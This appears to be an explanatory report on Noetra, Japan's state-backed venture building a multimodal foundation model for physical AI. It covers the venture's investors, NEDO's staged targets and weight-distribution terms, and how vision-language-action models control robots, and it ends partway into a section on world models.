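# The Physical AI Plan of Japan AI Foundation Model Development (now Noetra)

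## What the venture is and what physical AI means

Noetra is a Japanese company that develops artificial intelligence for robots and industrial machines. SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony led its founding, and it now heads a state project worth up to ¥1 trillion over five years. It first appeared in the news on 12 April 2026, under the name Japan AI Foundation Model Development. According to reports that day, each of the four companies had taken a stake of more than 10%, and the new company would have about 100 engineers building a model with roughly one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model) to control robots and machines.

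### What the April reports agreed on, and where they differed

The story came from the business daily Nikkei and the news agencies Jiji and Kyodo, not from a company announcement. Jiji Press attributed it to "informed sources" in *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. Kyodo relied on an unnamed source, according to the Indonesian outlet VOI, which retold the agency's report in *SoftBank, Sony, Honda Unite, Japan Form New Company to Develop AI*. The trillion-parameter figure comes from Nikkei, whose account was repeated in English by pieces such as DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China*. Months earlier, the daily Yomiuri had described a similar plan for a SoftBank-led company with more than ten member firms and about 100 engineers, due to start in the spring, according to The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic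 AI project*.

The reports disagreed about who had invested. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*, which follows Nikkei, lists Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and three large banks among companies that "have invested". Kyodo's report, as relayed by VOI, also lists the two steelmakers and the banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) as investors. Jiji Press, however, reported that several other firms were still negotiating to become minority shareholders. Jiji did not name them, so the steelmakers and banks may have agreed in principle but not yet signed.

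Nobody reported the exact size of the four main stakes either. Each is more than 10%, so SoftBank could own anything from just over a tenth of the company to a clear majority. The published figures neither support nor rule out The Decoder's description of the company as "a new Softbank unit".

More importantly, the reports disagreed about what the model was for. The accounts that follow Nikkei treat controlling machines as its whole purpose. The Decoder wrote of AI that can "autonomously control robots and machinery", and SiliconANGLE, in *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), of "a single goal", a model for autonomous machines. The two agencies described robot control as a later step. Kyodo's source expected the company to share a first model with other Japanese companies, and only then to develop further models, including AI to operate factory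 robots. A longer version of the Jiji text, which the Thai newspaper The Nation printed as *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026), likewise described robot control as the company's ultimate aim. The plans that the company and the government published that summer look much closer to the agencies' version.

### One factory robot and the terms that apply to it

Physical AI is AI that senses the physical world and acts in it through robots, vehicles or industrial machines. For example, it could control a robot arm that loads metal castings into a lathe. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) contrasts physical AI with software that interacts with users only on a screen.

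Most industrial robots have worked by teaching and playback. A technician guides the arm through the job, the controller (the conventional computer that drives its motors) records the positions, and the arm then repeats them precisely, thousands of times a day. This only works if every part lies in the same place at the same angle, so somebody has to design a fixture to hold it there. A council of Japanese ministries wrote in the government's AI Robotics Strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), that such robots are accurate and reliable but need teaching, process design and fixtures in advance, and cope badly with exceptions.

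Now suppose the castings arrive loose in a bin. No two lie the same way, so an arm following a recorded path will eventually miss. The arm has to use its cameras and force sensors to identify what is in front of it, choose a casting it can reach, and produce a movement that gets it out without hitting the bin wall. If the casting slips, the arm has to detect this and try something else. The ministries' council calls these steps recognition, planning and action generation, and adds that they must run in real time and work with the robot's safety systems.

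Engineers could train a model for this one bin from nothing, or they could start from a foundation model, a large model that its developers train on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. Such a model may already have learned from millions of other images what metal parts, bins and scratches look like. A model that handles several kinds of data is multimodal. In *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, Hironobu Tamba, who now runs Noetra and was then head of SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, used the word for systems that combine at least two of text, audio, images, video and sensor information. For the arm, a single model could process a work order, images of the bin and pressure readings from the gripper.

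Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the data. The parameters' final values are called weights. Because the weights are just a long list of numbers, their owner can give them to another company to run the model on its own computers. The factory might then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a few thousand recorded attempts to pick up its own castings. This changes the weights but costs far less than the original training because the model does not have to learn everything again.

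The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size and a poor guide to how well a robot will work with it. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each. The largest existing Japanese models have around 700 billion, according to DIGITIMES Asia's account of the Nikkei report. SoftBank's largest, Sarashina, has 460 billion, as the company stated in *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. Tamba had given a trillion as a medium- to long-term ambition for SoftBank's language models before the venture existed and before Sarashina was finished. The figure in the April reports therefore seems likely to have come from that programme rather than from an estimate of what robots need.

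A multimodal model can be very large and still be unable to control a robot. Given a picture of a bin of castings, it might correctly answer that the top one is upside down, but the robot's motors need a stream of target positions. The ministries' council therefore plans for two kinds of model. Noetra is to build the first, a domestic multimodal foundation model. Developers are to make the second, a robot foundation model, partly by distilling the first, which means training a smaller and faster model on its outputs.

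### The organisations and the new name

The SoftBank involved in the venture is SoftBank Corp., a telecommunications operator. Its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., is the investment company that has put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Junichi Miyakawa is chief executive of the operator and Masayoshi Son is chief executive of the parent, according to a press release from SoftBank (2025) on a joint venture with OpenAI. SiliconANGLE named the parent as the founder of the new company, but Jiji Press named the operator, as did the founders in July.

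The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes the policy and provides the subsidy. Its funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), runs the programme and began accepting proposals in late March 2026. On 30 June NEDO selected two applicants, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and Noetra. NEDO's notice, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, lists Noetra as "formerly Japan AI Foundation Model Development", which confirms that it is the company in the April reports.

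In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), industry minister Ryosei Akazawa said that Noetra develops and provides the foundation model, while AIST does supporting research with institutes in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. The finished model then goes to "AI developers and users in Japan", some of whom may use it for business abroad. The government calls the project FRONTia. GENIAC, METI's support programme for generative AI, describes it as having a development track under Noetra and an exploratory track under AIST.

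Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, has a larger role than the April reports described. Kyodo, as relayed by VOI, reported that SoftBank and NEC would lead the early work and Preferred Networks would join later. The firm has since become an investor, and its chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, is to lead model development at Noetra while also serving as a technical director on AIST's track, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). Tamba left SoftBank to become Noetra's president, as Stan (2026) reported in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*.

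The public launch followed on 16 July at a Tokyo hotel, with a video message from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and a speech by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. GENIAC, METI's programme, summarised both in its *Event Report* (2026). *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, a joint release by Noetra and its four core members that Honda also carries, sets out a staged plan that starts with a language and reasoning model and only reaches physical space around fiscal 2030 (Japan's fiscal years begin in April). The release gives no parameter count or shareholding percentages.

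### The 44 investors

Noetra has raised money from 44 companies and organisations, according to the joint release. The founders name 42 "major participating companies", the four of them included. They do not state outright that all 42 are shareholders, though the closeness of the numbers suggests it, and on that reading two investors remain unnamed. Sorted by main business, the list looks like this:

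| Industry | Named companies |
|---|---|
| Electronics, electrical equipment and IT | Sony, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Sharp, Oki, Omron, Murata |
| Chip-making equipment and scientific instruments | Tokyo Electron, Shimadzu |
| Robots and heavy machinery | Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries |
| Machine tools | DMG Mori, Okuma, Yamazaki Mazak |
| Steel | Nippon Steel, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel |
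| Cars and motorcycles | Honda |
| Chemicals, drugs, air conditioning, printing | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, Daikin, Toppan |
| Construction, energy, logistics | Kajima, Daiwa House, JERA, SG Holdings |
| Telecommunications and internet | SoftBank, KDDI Research, Rakuten |
| AI development | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Matsuo Institute |
| Banks and insurers | MUFG Bank, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance |

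Roughly 25 of the 42 make physical goods, and several of them compete directly. Fanuc competes with Yaskawa in robots, and all three machine-tool builders compete with one another. Jiji Press' sources were still negotiating in April, but both steelmakers and all three banks in that month's reports had joined by July. So had JFE Steel, which those reports had not mentioned.

Honda is the only carmaker on the list. The absence of Toyota and Nissan is striking for a project about machines that move. Toyota does have an indirect link through Preferred Networks, which holds a stake in Noetra. ChinaTechNews.com's *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) mentions that Toyota backs Preferred Networks. That does not make Toyota a member of Noetra, and nothing published so far shows Toyota itself taking part.

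### Ten million robots for a smaller workforce

The government's first reason for paying is demographic. Japan's population fell for 14 straight years through 2024, and Digital Today reports a projection that the working-age population will drop by about 15 million over the next 20 years. DIGITIMES Asia gives a shortfall of 11 million workers by 2040. The two figures do not conflict, because the shortfall depends on how many workers employers will want as well as how many they will find.

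The government aims to put about 10 million AI robots to work in Japan by 2040. METI officials presented the AI Robotics Strategy on 30 April in the slides *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), which listed 16 sectors and gave no number of robots among the main goals. The revised text, dated 27 May, adds the 10 million target and two sectors, bringing the total to 18. The new sectors are medicine, and food service combined with food manufacturing. The others include shipbuilding, logistics, construction, retail, nursing care, farming, disaster response, police work and defence. Manufacturing is included only for small batches of many different products, where teaching and playback is least worthwhile because every new product requires new teaching and often a new fixture.

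In its overview of the strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略 概要* (2026), the ministries' council starts with simpler jobs that many sectors share, such as inspection rounds, carrying goods, cleaning and stacking pallets, along with welding and painting. Work that needs dexterous fingers comes later, from about 2030. A robot that patrols a warehouse at night frees some of a guard's hours but perhaps not the whole post, so it would be a mistake to count the 10 million as replacements for 11 million missing workers. In the full strategy, the council also conceded that Japan's robot plans of 2015 and 2019 produced trials and early examples but much less everyday use than the government had hoped for, partly because demand never grew large enough to justify mass production.

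The council left self-driving cars and drones outside the strategy's direct scope because their markets and regulations differ too much, although they share much of the same technology. Honda's autonomous vehicles, which SiliconANGLE in April expected to be the first machines to use the new model, would therefore not count towards the target of 10 million.

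## What Noetra plans to build, stage by stage

The joint release that Honda published divides Noetra's plan into three stages. Their dates match two deadlines that NEDO set in its March 2026 basic plan for the project, before it chose anyone to do the work.

| Stage | Noetra's date | Data the model handles | NEDO's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Text | None |
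| Omni-modal model | By fiscal 2028 | Text, images, video and sound | Interim target, March 2029 |
| Real-world native AI | Fiscal 2030 | The same, plus space and physical properties | Final target, March 2031 |

Fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029 and fiscal 2030 in March 2031, so the company has not promised to complete either of the two later stages earlier than NEDO requires.

### From text to physical space

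The reasoning model takes in and produces text. Noetra wants it to be good at Japanese, logical reasoning and following instructions, and intends it as the core of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. For the robot arm that loads castings into a lathe, such a model could turn a supervisor's note ("small flanges before lunch, and put anything cracked aside") into an ordered list of jobs. It could also look up an alarm code in the lathe's manual and suggest a remedy. However, it could not locate a casting in the bin, because it does not process camera images.

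In slides from February 2026, METI and NEDO said their first aim for the model was to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. A company that switches to Noetra's first model can therefore expect few new capabilities. The main gain would be a domestic model to build on. In its summary of the winning proposal, NEDO says it wants one because Japanese developers currently build their specialised models on foreign ones, which adds to the country's digital trade deficit and leaves them unsure of continued supply.

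The omni-modal model would make the arm's cameras useful. It could compare an image of the bin with the work order and report that the top casting is upside down, or detect from a microphone recording that the cutting tool has begun to vibrate. The joint release does not specify whether the model will produce images, video and sound or only take them in. NEDO's interim target partly answers this by requiring that, by March 2029, the model can recognise and reason about such data and serve as a source of synthetic data (training data produced by a model or simulator) for companies that train their own models.

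Noetra's technical staff gave a few more details at a workshop on 17 July, which GENIAC (2026) summarised. Daisuke Okanohara, who leads the model development, described plans for a "reasoning foundation model" and a "generative foundation model". Yoshihisa Ijiri of Noetra's Development Strategy Office said that research into image generation would begin alongside the work on speech, vision and language. The synthetic data will therefore probably include images and perhaps video, though these may come from a separate model.

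Real-world native AI is the vaguest of the three stages. In the basic plan, NEDO uses the term for AI that treats the digital and physical domains as one by consistently combining many kinds of data. This stage adds spatial information and physical properties, and the February slides give wear and heat as examples. According to NEDO's summary of the proposal, the aim is to recognise, reproduce and predict the real world, and the planned products include a "world foundation model". This is a type of world model, which predicts how a scene will change.

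The arm mainly needs predictions of whether the rest of the pile will slide if it pulls out the casting at the lower left, and of how hard the gripper must squeeze an oily surface. An omni-modal model can describe the pile and might make a decent guess, but it has had no systematic training on weight or friction.

The promises also get weaker at this stage. The founders say only that Noetra "will pursue the realization" of real-world native AI, and NEDO summarizes the proposal as aiming to contribute to it. NEDO's final target is firmer because it requires a model that can reason about physical properties by March 2031, though how well the model must do this is a separate question.

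### A base for other companies' models

None of these descriptions includes commands for motors among the outputs. The same is true of the three development items in NEDO's basic plan:

- a foundation model with the general abilities that many uses share, such as knowledge, logical reasoning and following instructions
- techniques for processing images, video, sound, spatial information and physical properties together
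- techniques for extending the model towards real-world tasks and physical AI, and for evaluating it there

These items run in parallel, so they don't correspond to Noetra's three stages. In its call for proposals, NEDO refused applications that covered only some of them. The multimodal item also includes physical properties, so work on those should begin well before fiscal 2030.

NEDO wants the finished model to be a foundation on which others develop "company models" and "high-efficiency models" for physical AI. Company models are those that firms adapt to their own work, while high-efficiency models presumably include smaller ones that can run on a robot or use less electricity. NEDO sets no target for moving an arm, for how long a movement may take or for stopping safely when a person steps in the way. It wants an interim release of the omni-modal model in 2029 so that companies can start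 building on it while Noetra spends two more years on the final version.

This is very different from the April reports of a model that would control robots and machinery by itself. Their wording fits another government programme much better. At the February briefing, METI and NEDO invited applications for robot foundation models, with a budget of about ¥20 billion. They defined these as models that sit inside a machine and directly control its hardware. The call covered only machines that use public infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, drones and autonomous ships. A later call was to cover factory robots, humanoids and other multi-purpose machines. Applicants had to test their model where they meant to use it, and METI and NEDO recommended applying jointly with the manufacturer or user who would decide whether to adopt it.

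METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) announced two projects on robot foundation models on 14 May. The timing matches the February call. If METI had expected Noetra to deliver the control model as well, it would have had less reason to pay other developers for one.

The two programmes are nevertheless connected. Developers of robot foundation models have to pass their results back to Noetra's project, and METI and NEDO can, where necessary, instruct them on which models to use as a base and for generating synthetic data. Once Noetra has a model to offer, the government will therefore be able to steer these developers towards it, though the slides do not say that it will.

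The people leading the project clearly do have moving machines in mind, though. At the July workshop, Okanohara described the objective as AI "that can understand the real world and take concrete action". His company, Preferred Networks, says physical AI has to handle control as well as recognition, reasoning and planning. The April reports seem to have described what those leaders hope the model will lead to, while NEDO's plan covers what Noetra has to deliver.

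### Who receives the weights, and on what terms

NEDO, not Noetra, is to hold the intellectual property in the model. A Japanese rule similar to the US Bayh-Dole Act lets companies keep the rights to inventions they make under government research contracts. In the call for proposals, NEDO excluded Noetra's part of the project from this rule. It argued that the model will be most useful as social infrastructure for a wide range of businesses in Japan, and that no single company should have a monopoly on commercialising it.

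Noetra is to start providing the trained weights during the project to Japanese companies that develop or use AI models. A recipient could fine-tune the model without sending factory data to anyone else. The published terms give Noetra's 44 investors no exclusive right to the weights, so a company that did not invest, such as Toyota, could apparently fine-tune the same model as an investor such as Honda. Investors may still get earlier access to the weights or some influence over what Noetra builds first, but neither the joint release nor NEDO's summary promises them this.

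Much is still undecided, including the price and the licence. NEDO's summary says that Noetra will publish the weights "within Japan" and manage their publication with transparency and the public interest in mind. To keep the weights within Japan, Noetra would probably have to register recipients or make them accept a licence that restricts passing the weights on. This would make the model less open than models that anyone can download, including the foreign ones it is supposed to replace.

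The position of foreign firms is particularly unclear. NEDO refers to "Japanese" developers and users in one place and to businesses "within Japan" in another. A Japanese subsidiary of a German carmaker would meet the second description but perhaps not the first. Exports raise a related problem, since a Japanese robot maker might sell an arm abroad with a fine-tuned copy of the model inside. Minister Akazawa's remark that some recipients may use the model for business overseas suggests that the government wants to allow this, but it does not settle whether the foreign buyer may inspect, copy or further train the weights.

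Export law could set some of the limits. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Noetra will open its models to Japanese companies in line with the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Japan's main export control law. The joint release and NEDO's summary do not mention this, so it needs confirmation, but it is plausible because NEDO's call requires contractors to guard against technology leaking abroad.

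NEDO had not finished working out the terms when it chose Noetra. In a May 2026 specification, it sought a contractor to advise on which results to open or keep closed, how to maintain the model, and how to spread its use among Japanese businesses. That contract runs until March 2028, so the first models may well reach companies under provisional terms.

### Two tracks with overlapping leaders

NEDO split the work into a development track and an exploratory track because it doubted that one company, or even one country, could keep up with the field alone. AIST and its research partners are to share with Noetra whatever might improve its model.

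Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, which agrees with the April reports. Ijiri said at the workshop that the company would first hire and train a large group and then divide it among four departments, for language models, omni-modal models, world models and strategic research. According to the joint release, the organisation centres on engineers on loan from the core member companies and investors, AIST, Preferred Networks and others. This gave Noetra experienced staff quickly, but their employers could presumably call them back.

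The exploratory track has five research areas, each under its own director:

| Research area | Director | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Principle discovery and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Preferred Networks | Finding out how models work inside; learning from little data and continuing to learn over time |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra | Generating images and video that obey physics; analysing how people handle objects |
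| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon University | Processing speech, background noise, music and signals from the body |
| Robots and digital twins (simulated copies of real machines or sites) | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Robots that work with people; transferring skills between robots with different bodies |
| Agents | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon University | Cooperation among many agents; inferring needs that users have not stated |

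Domae plans a "collaborative" vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. This is the most direct plan for controlling robots in FRONTia, and it is part of AIST's research, not the work of Noetra's four departments.

This division may also affect who can use the result. NEDO kept the ordinary intellectual property rule for the exploratory track, so institutions can keep the rights to their inventions. Companies would therefore not automatically get a VLA from Domae's group on the same terms as Noetra's weights.

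Okanohara and Ijiri each have a post in both tracks. This should make it easier to move promising research results into the model, but it also means they help decide whether Noetra uses research they proposed. Okanohara also has his own company to run.

Along with its chief executive, Preferred Networks brings several of the engineers who built its PLaMo language models from scratch. They are joining Noetra on secondment and include their head, Daisuke Tanaka. NEDO's selection criteria included experience in building foundation models from scratch, combining different kinds of data and running large numbers of AI chips. Preferred Networks also has some experience with machines, as it sells a mobile robot called Kachaka and has developed control systems for oil refineries.

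Preferred Networks' English announcement of its participation is dated 16 June 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. It refers to the selection of Noetra and AIST, which NEDO did not announce until 30 June. NEDO's published timetable scheduled the contract committee meeting for mid-June and the decision for late June. Someone most likely wrote June instead of July, since Noetra launched publicly on 16 July, but Preferred Networks has not confirmed this.

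### How NEDO will measure success

For now, NEDO expects to use existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for comparing models, to cover general knowledge, logical reasoning, and reasoning that involves images and other data. NEDO acknowledges in the basic plan that there is no established measure of multimodal ability, so it intends to review the targets every year with a board at METI and a committee of outside experts.

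Applicants had to propose numerical goals, such as benchmark scores, but the public summary of the winning proposal contains no numbers. The May specification suggests that NEDO had not yet set the official thresholds, because it wanted the contractor to help choose both the benchmarks and the levels the model must reach. Energy efficiency is to be one of the criteria.

Some flexibility makes sense because a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones in 2026 could be useless by 2031, and a fixed list would reward Noetra for solving old problems. But officials can also lower the targets, and outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the project had succeeded. NEDO's yearly review will at least test the models whose weights companies can get, so Noetra cannot pass with a better model that it keeps to itself.

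A larger problem is that high scores on these benchmarks would be weak evidence that the model is useful for robots. A model might answer every question about a photograph of the bin and still be a poor base for a model that controls a robot reaching into it. NEDO's plan includes developing evaluation methods for real-world tasks, which suggests that it is aware of the gap. NEDO also proposes to look at how widely companies use the model and to interview them about it. This is probably a better test than any benchmark for a model that others are supposed to build on, but the results will come late. In the longer term, NEDO wants to track Japanese companies' world market share and the cut in industrial emissions, and it has asked the contractor to suggest how to measure them.

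There is also no official target for the model's size. The figure of one trillion parameters that Nikkei reported in April does not appear in the basic plan, the summary of the winning proposal or the joint release. It does appear in an older official document, NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, but that document is about a different project. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, Preferred Elements, then a subsidiary of Preferred Networks, developed a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters and ran a trial of the initial training of a language model with one trillion.

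Noetra has not published a parameter count, so the trillion parameters reported by Nikkei can't yet be counted as part of its plan. Nikkei's sources may have carried the number over from the Preferred Elements project or from SoftBank's similar goal for its own language models. The number could still be right, because a very large model can be useful for distillation even if no robot could run it.

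### Where the first model stands in December 2026

Noetra does not appear to have announced a finished model as of early December 2026, but it is not late. When METI announced the funding on 30 June, Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported that Noetra and AIST would release a foundation model as early as the fiscal year ending 31 March 2027. They would then release an improved version every year, using data from manufacturers and other companies.

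Stan gives fiscal 2027 for the reasoning model, citing the founders' joint announcement. This looks like a misreading, because the announcement refers to "the fiscal year ending March 31, 2027", which is fiscal 2026 in Japan. The mistake makes the deadline a year too late.

The founders' wording is more cautious than Jiji's. They say Noetra aims to build the reasoning model in phases starting in fiscal 2026 and will release its models in stages, depending on research progress and practical use. Read strictly, this commits the company to start work by March 2027, but not to release any models by then.

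The latest official account of the work, dated 6 August, describes the July workshop, when the year's priority was still recruiting and training staff. NEDO scheduled the contract signing for late August. If the contract was signed on time, Noetra will have had about seven months under contract by the end of the fiscal year, a short time to assemble a team and train a large model from scratch. Noetra could save time by starting from a member's existing model, such as SoftBank's Sarashina or Preferred Networks' PLaMo. The joint release mentions using the members' existing technology but names neither model as a starting point.

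## How a foundation model can control a robot or a machine

Noetra's first model will output text, but a robot arm needs a stream of target positions for its joints. To produce these, developers usually use a vision-language-action model (VLA). They take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots until it also outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works in this field and traces the name to RT-2, a model from July 2023.

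### From camera image to motor

If the arm at the lathe receives the instruction "load the next flange", the VLA's inputs are that instruction, an image from a camera above the bin, perhaps another from a camera on the wrist, and the current joint angles. Kadam and Parsa write the model as a probability distribution, π(A | o), where o is all the inputs and A is the next few movements, which engineers call an action chunk.

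A vision-language model first converts the images and words into long lists of numbers, which relate the word "flange" to the pixels that show one. It needs its earlier training on pictures and text from the web to do this, because nobody has robot recordings of every kind of metal part.

The action part of the VLA then combines these numbers with the joint angles and outputs a chunk. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, a chunk of 50 movements is a table of 50 rows with seven numbers each. Each row gives the target joint angles and gripper opening for one instant.

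The robot's controller works through the rows, fills in the points between them and adjusts the motors to keep the arm on course. It runs much more often than the learned model. In object-throwing experiments described by the AIST researcher 花井 (2026) in *フィジカルAIに関する取組みとVLAの評価*, the model's accelerations come at 20 per second, while the real robot runs at 480 steps per second. While the controller runs, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

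The same scheme could also control a machine without joints, such as a lathe. The model would output a feed rate and a spindle speed, and the lathe's own controller would carry them out. But the published work is mostly about arms, humanoids and robots that drive or walk, so applying the scheme to machine tools is an extrapolation.

### Learning to imitate a person

For most training data, people steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then minimises a simple quantity:

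loss = −log π(A | o), averaged over all recordings

The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the movements that the person actually made. It does not measure whether the casting ended up in the lathe, so a clumsy demonstration counts as much as a neat one. The recordings also contain few situations where something has already gone wrong. If the arm drifts a centimetre off the usual path, its cameras record images unlike those in training, the next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Chunks reduce this problem because the model makes fewer separate predictions.

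Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, addressed the first weakness in its model π*0.6 (November 2025). It trained an additional model to estimate how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out, and gave this estimate to the VLA during training. The VLA could then learn from the robot's own failed attempts as well as from demonstrations. The startup tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by roughly half, according to Kadam and Parsa.

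Developers also have to choose how the model represents a movement. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into small intervals and output the number of an interval as if it were a word. This let its developers keep the language model unchanged, but it is slow and too coarse for quick, delicate work. A model can instead predict the movement's numerical values directly, which can work well when the job is narrow and the demonstrations are alike. But if half the demonstrators gripped the casting from the left and half from the right, a model that minimises its average squared error will aim for the middle and close the gripper in front of the part.

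### Flow matching

Most of the leading systems now use flow matching, which can keep the left grip and the right grip apart. In training, the computer takes a recorded chunk A, a chunk N of random noise of the same size, and a random number s between 0 and 1. It mixes the two:

X = (1 − s)N + sA

The straight line from the noise to the recorded chunk has the direction A − N. The model receives the mixture X, the value of s and the inputs o, and learns to predict that direction, v:

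loss = ‖v(X, s, o) − (A − N)‖², averaged over recordings, noise and values of s

Suppose one number in the chunk has a recorded value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.2. Halfway along, at s = 0.5, the mixture is 0.3 and the correct direction is 1.0.

When the robot is working, the model has no recorded chunk to aim for, so it starts from noise, predicts a direction, moves a tenth of the way and predicts again. In the example, ten steps of 0.1 each lead from −0.2 to 0.8. At first, the predicted direction is a blend of the directions towards the two grips. Once the half-finished chunk is closer to one grip, the predictions lead towards that grip. Starting from different noise can lead to the other grip.

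Diffusion, an older method related to this one, trains a model to remove noise from a movement in stages. Diffusion Policy, a 2023 model, beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average. Both diffusion and the newer method need several passes through the action part for each chunk, which may take too long for a moving arm.

### What 200 milliseconds cost

If a model takes 200 milliseconds to turn an image into a movement, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 20 cm before the new movement can begin. The table applies the same calculation to model speeds that Kadam and Parsa collected from the developers' papers. The developers used different computers, so the comparison is rough.

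| Model | Parameters | Reported speed | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 55 billion | 1–3 predictions per second | 33–100 cm |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | About 6 predictions per second | 17 cm |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Not published | About 250 ms, including a cloud computer | 25 cm |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 73 ms per chunk | 7 cm |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | 64 ms per chunk | 6 cm |

Chunks let the arm keep moving during such delays. At 50 movements per second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second, so a model that needs 200 ms has plenty of time to compute the next one. A chunk from Nvidia's GR00T N1 has 16 movements at 120 per second, so it lasts only 133 ms, and computing it takes about half that time.

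A long chunk makes the robot slower to react. If the casting slips out of the gripper 100 ms after a one-second chunk begins, the arm will carry out the remaining 900 ms as planned unless something interrupts it. Engineers can replace the chunk early, but then the model has to run more often.

Joining the chunks is also difficult. A robot that waits for each new chunk stops and starts, while one that computes the next chunk as it moves may jerk when it switches, because the new plan starts from an outdated image. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published a remedy called real-time chunking. With a 200 ms delay and 50 movements per second, the arm carries out ten movements before the new chunk is ready. The method fixes those ten in advance and has the model fill in the other 40 so that they follow smoothly. It works on existing flow-matching and diffusion models without retraining.

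### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Larger models generally take longer to produce each output. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second. Even if the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model fitted on one such chip, reading them once would take 0.6 seconds, in which time a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 60 cm. Engineers can shorten this delay by spreading the model over many chips or using only part of it for each output, but the model would still need a rack of computers, which is too large to mount on a robot arm.

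Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, and some have fewer than one billion. SimVLA, with half a billion, matched much larger models once its developers standardised the training recipe. A few developers are building larger models instead. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes one for robot hands with a 100-millisecond control loop, but gives no test results.

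Many designs therefore split the work. In GR00T N1, a vision-language model interprets the scene ten times a second and passes its internal representation of it to a smaller action part, which produces movements for 120 time steps a second. Nvidia trained the two together. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a looser pairing at Google DeepMind. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the scene, plans the task and checks progress, while a separate VLA moves the robot.

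Developers who want to build a pairing like GR00T's with Noetra's model need its weights, because training has to connect the two parts. A pairing like Google's can work with an unmodified model on a server in the factory. That model might send an instruction such as "take the flange at the back left" every few seconds, and a smaller model on the robot would carry it out. Choosing the flange would require Noetra's omni-modal model rather than its text-only one.

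Some robot control models are already built on general models, much as Noetra plans for other developers to do with its model. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Google's open Gemma 3 model, which has four billion parameters, and added an action component with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. GR00T N1.7 uses Cosmos-Reason2, a two-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Cosmos family for physical AI. If Noetra's model ended up with around a trillion parameters, robot developers would need a much smaller version to use it in the same way.

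Distillation can produce a small model from a large one. The training objective is much the same as for imitating a person, except that the large model's outputs replace the human movements. The small model can be fast because it only has to handle the inputs that occur in its own job.

But developers can only distil what the large model outputs, and Noetra's plans do not include models that output joint angles. A robot maker could use Noetra's models to train a small model to recognise parts or break a work order into steps. The movements would still have to come from robot recordings or an existing control model.

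Distillation can also train a broad model from narrow ones. 花井 lists π0.7 as an example of distillation into a generalist model, and Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model performs as well as models the company had fine-tuned for single tasks.

Even with a small base model, adding an action part can damage what the vision-language model has learned about words and objects. The new part's outputs are close to random at first, and the corrections that flow back from it during training can cause this damage. Physical Intelligence blocks those corrections and trains the vision-language model separately on a simpler version of the movements. Companies that fine-tune Noetra's model for robots will probably face the same problem.

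### Predicting the result of a movement

A VLA goes from a situation to a movement. A world model goes from a situation and a movement to the situation that follows.

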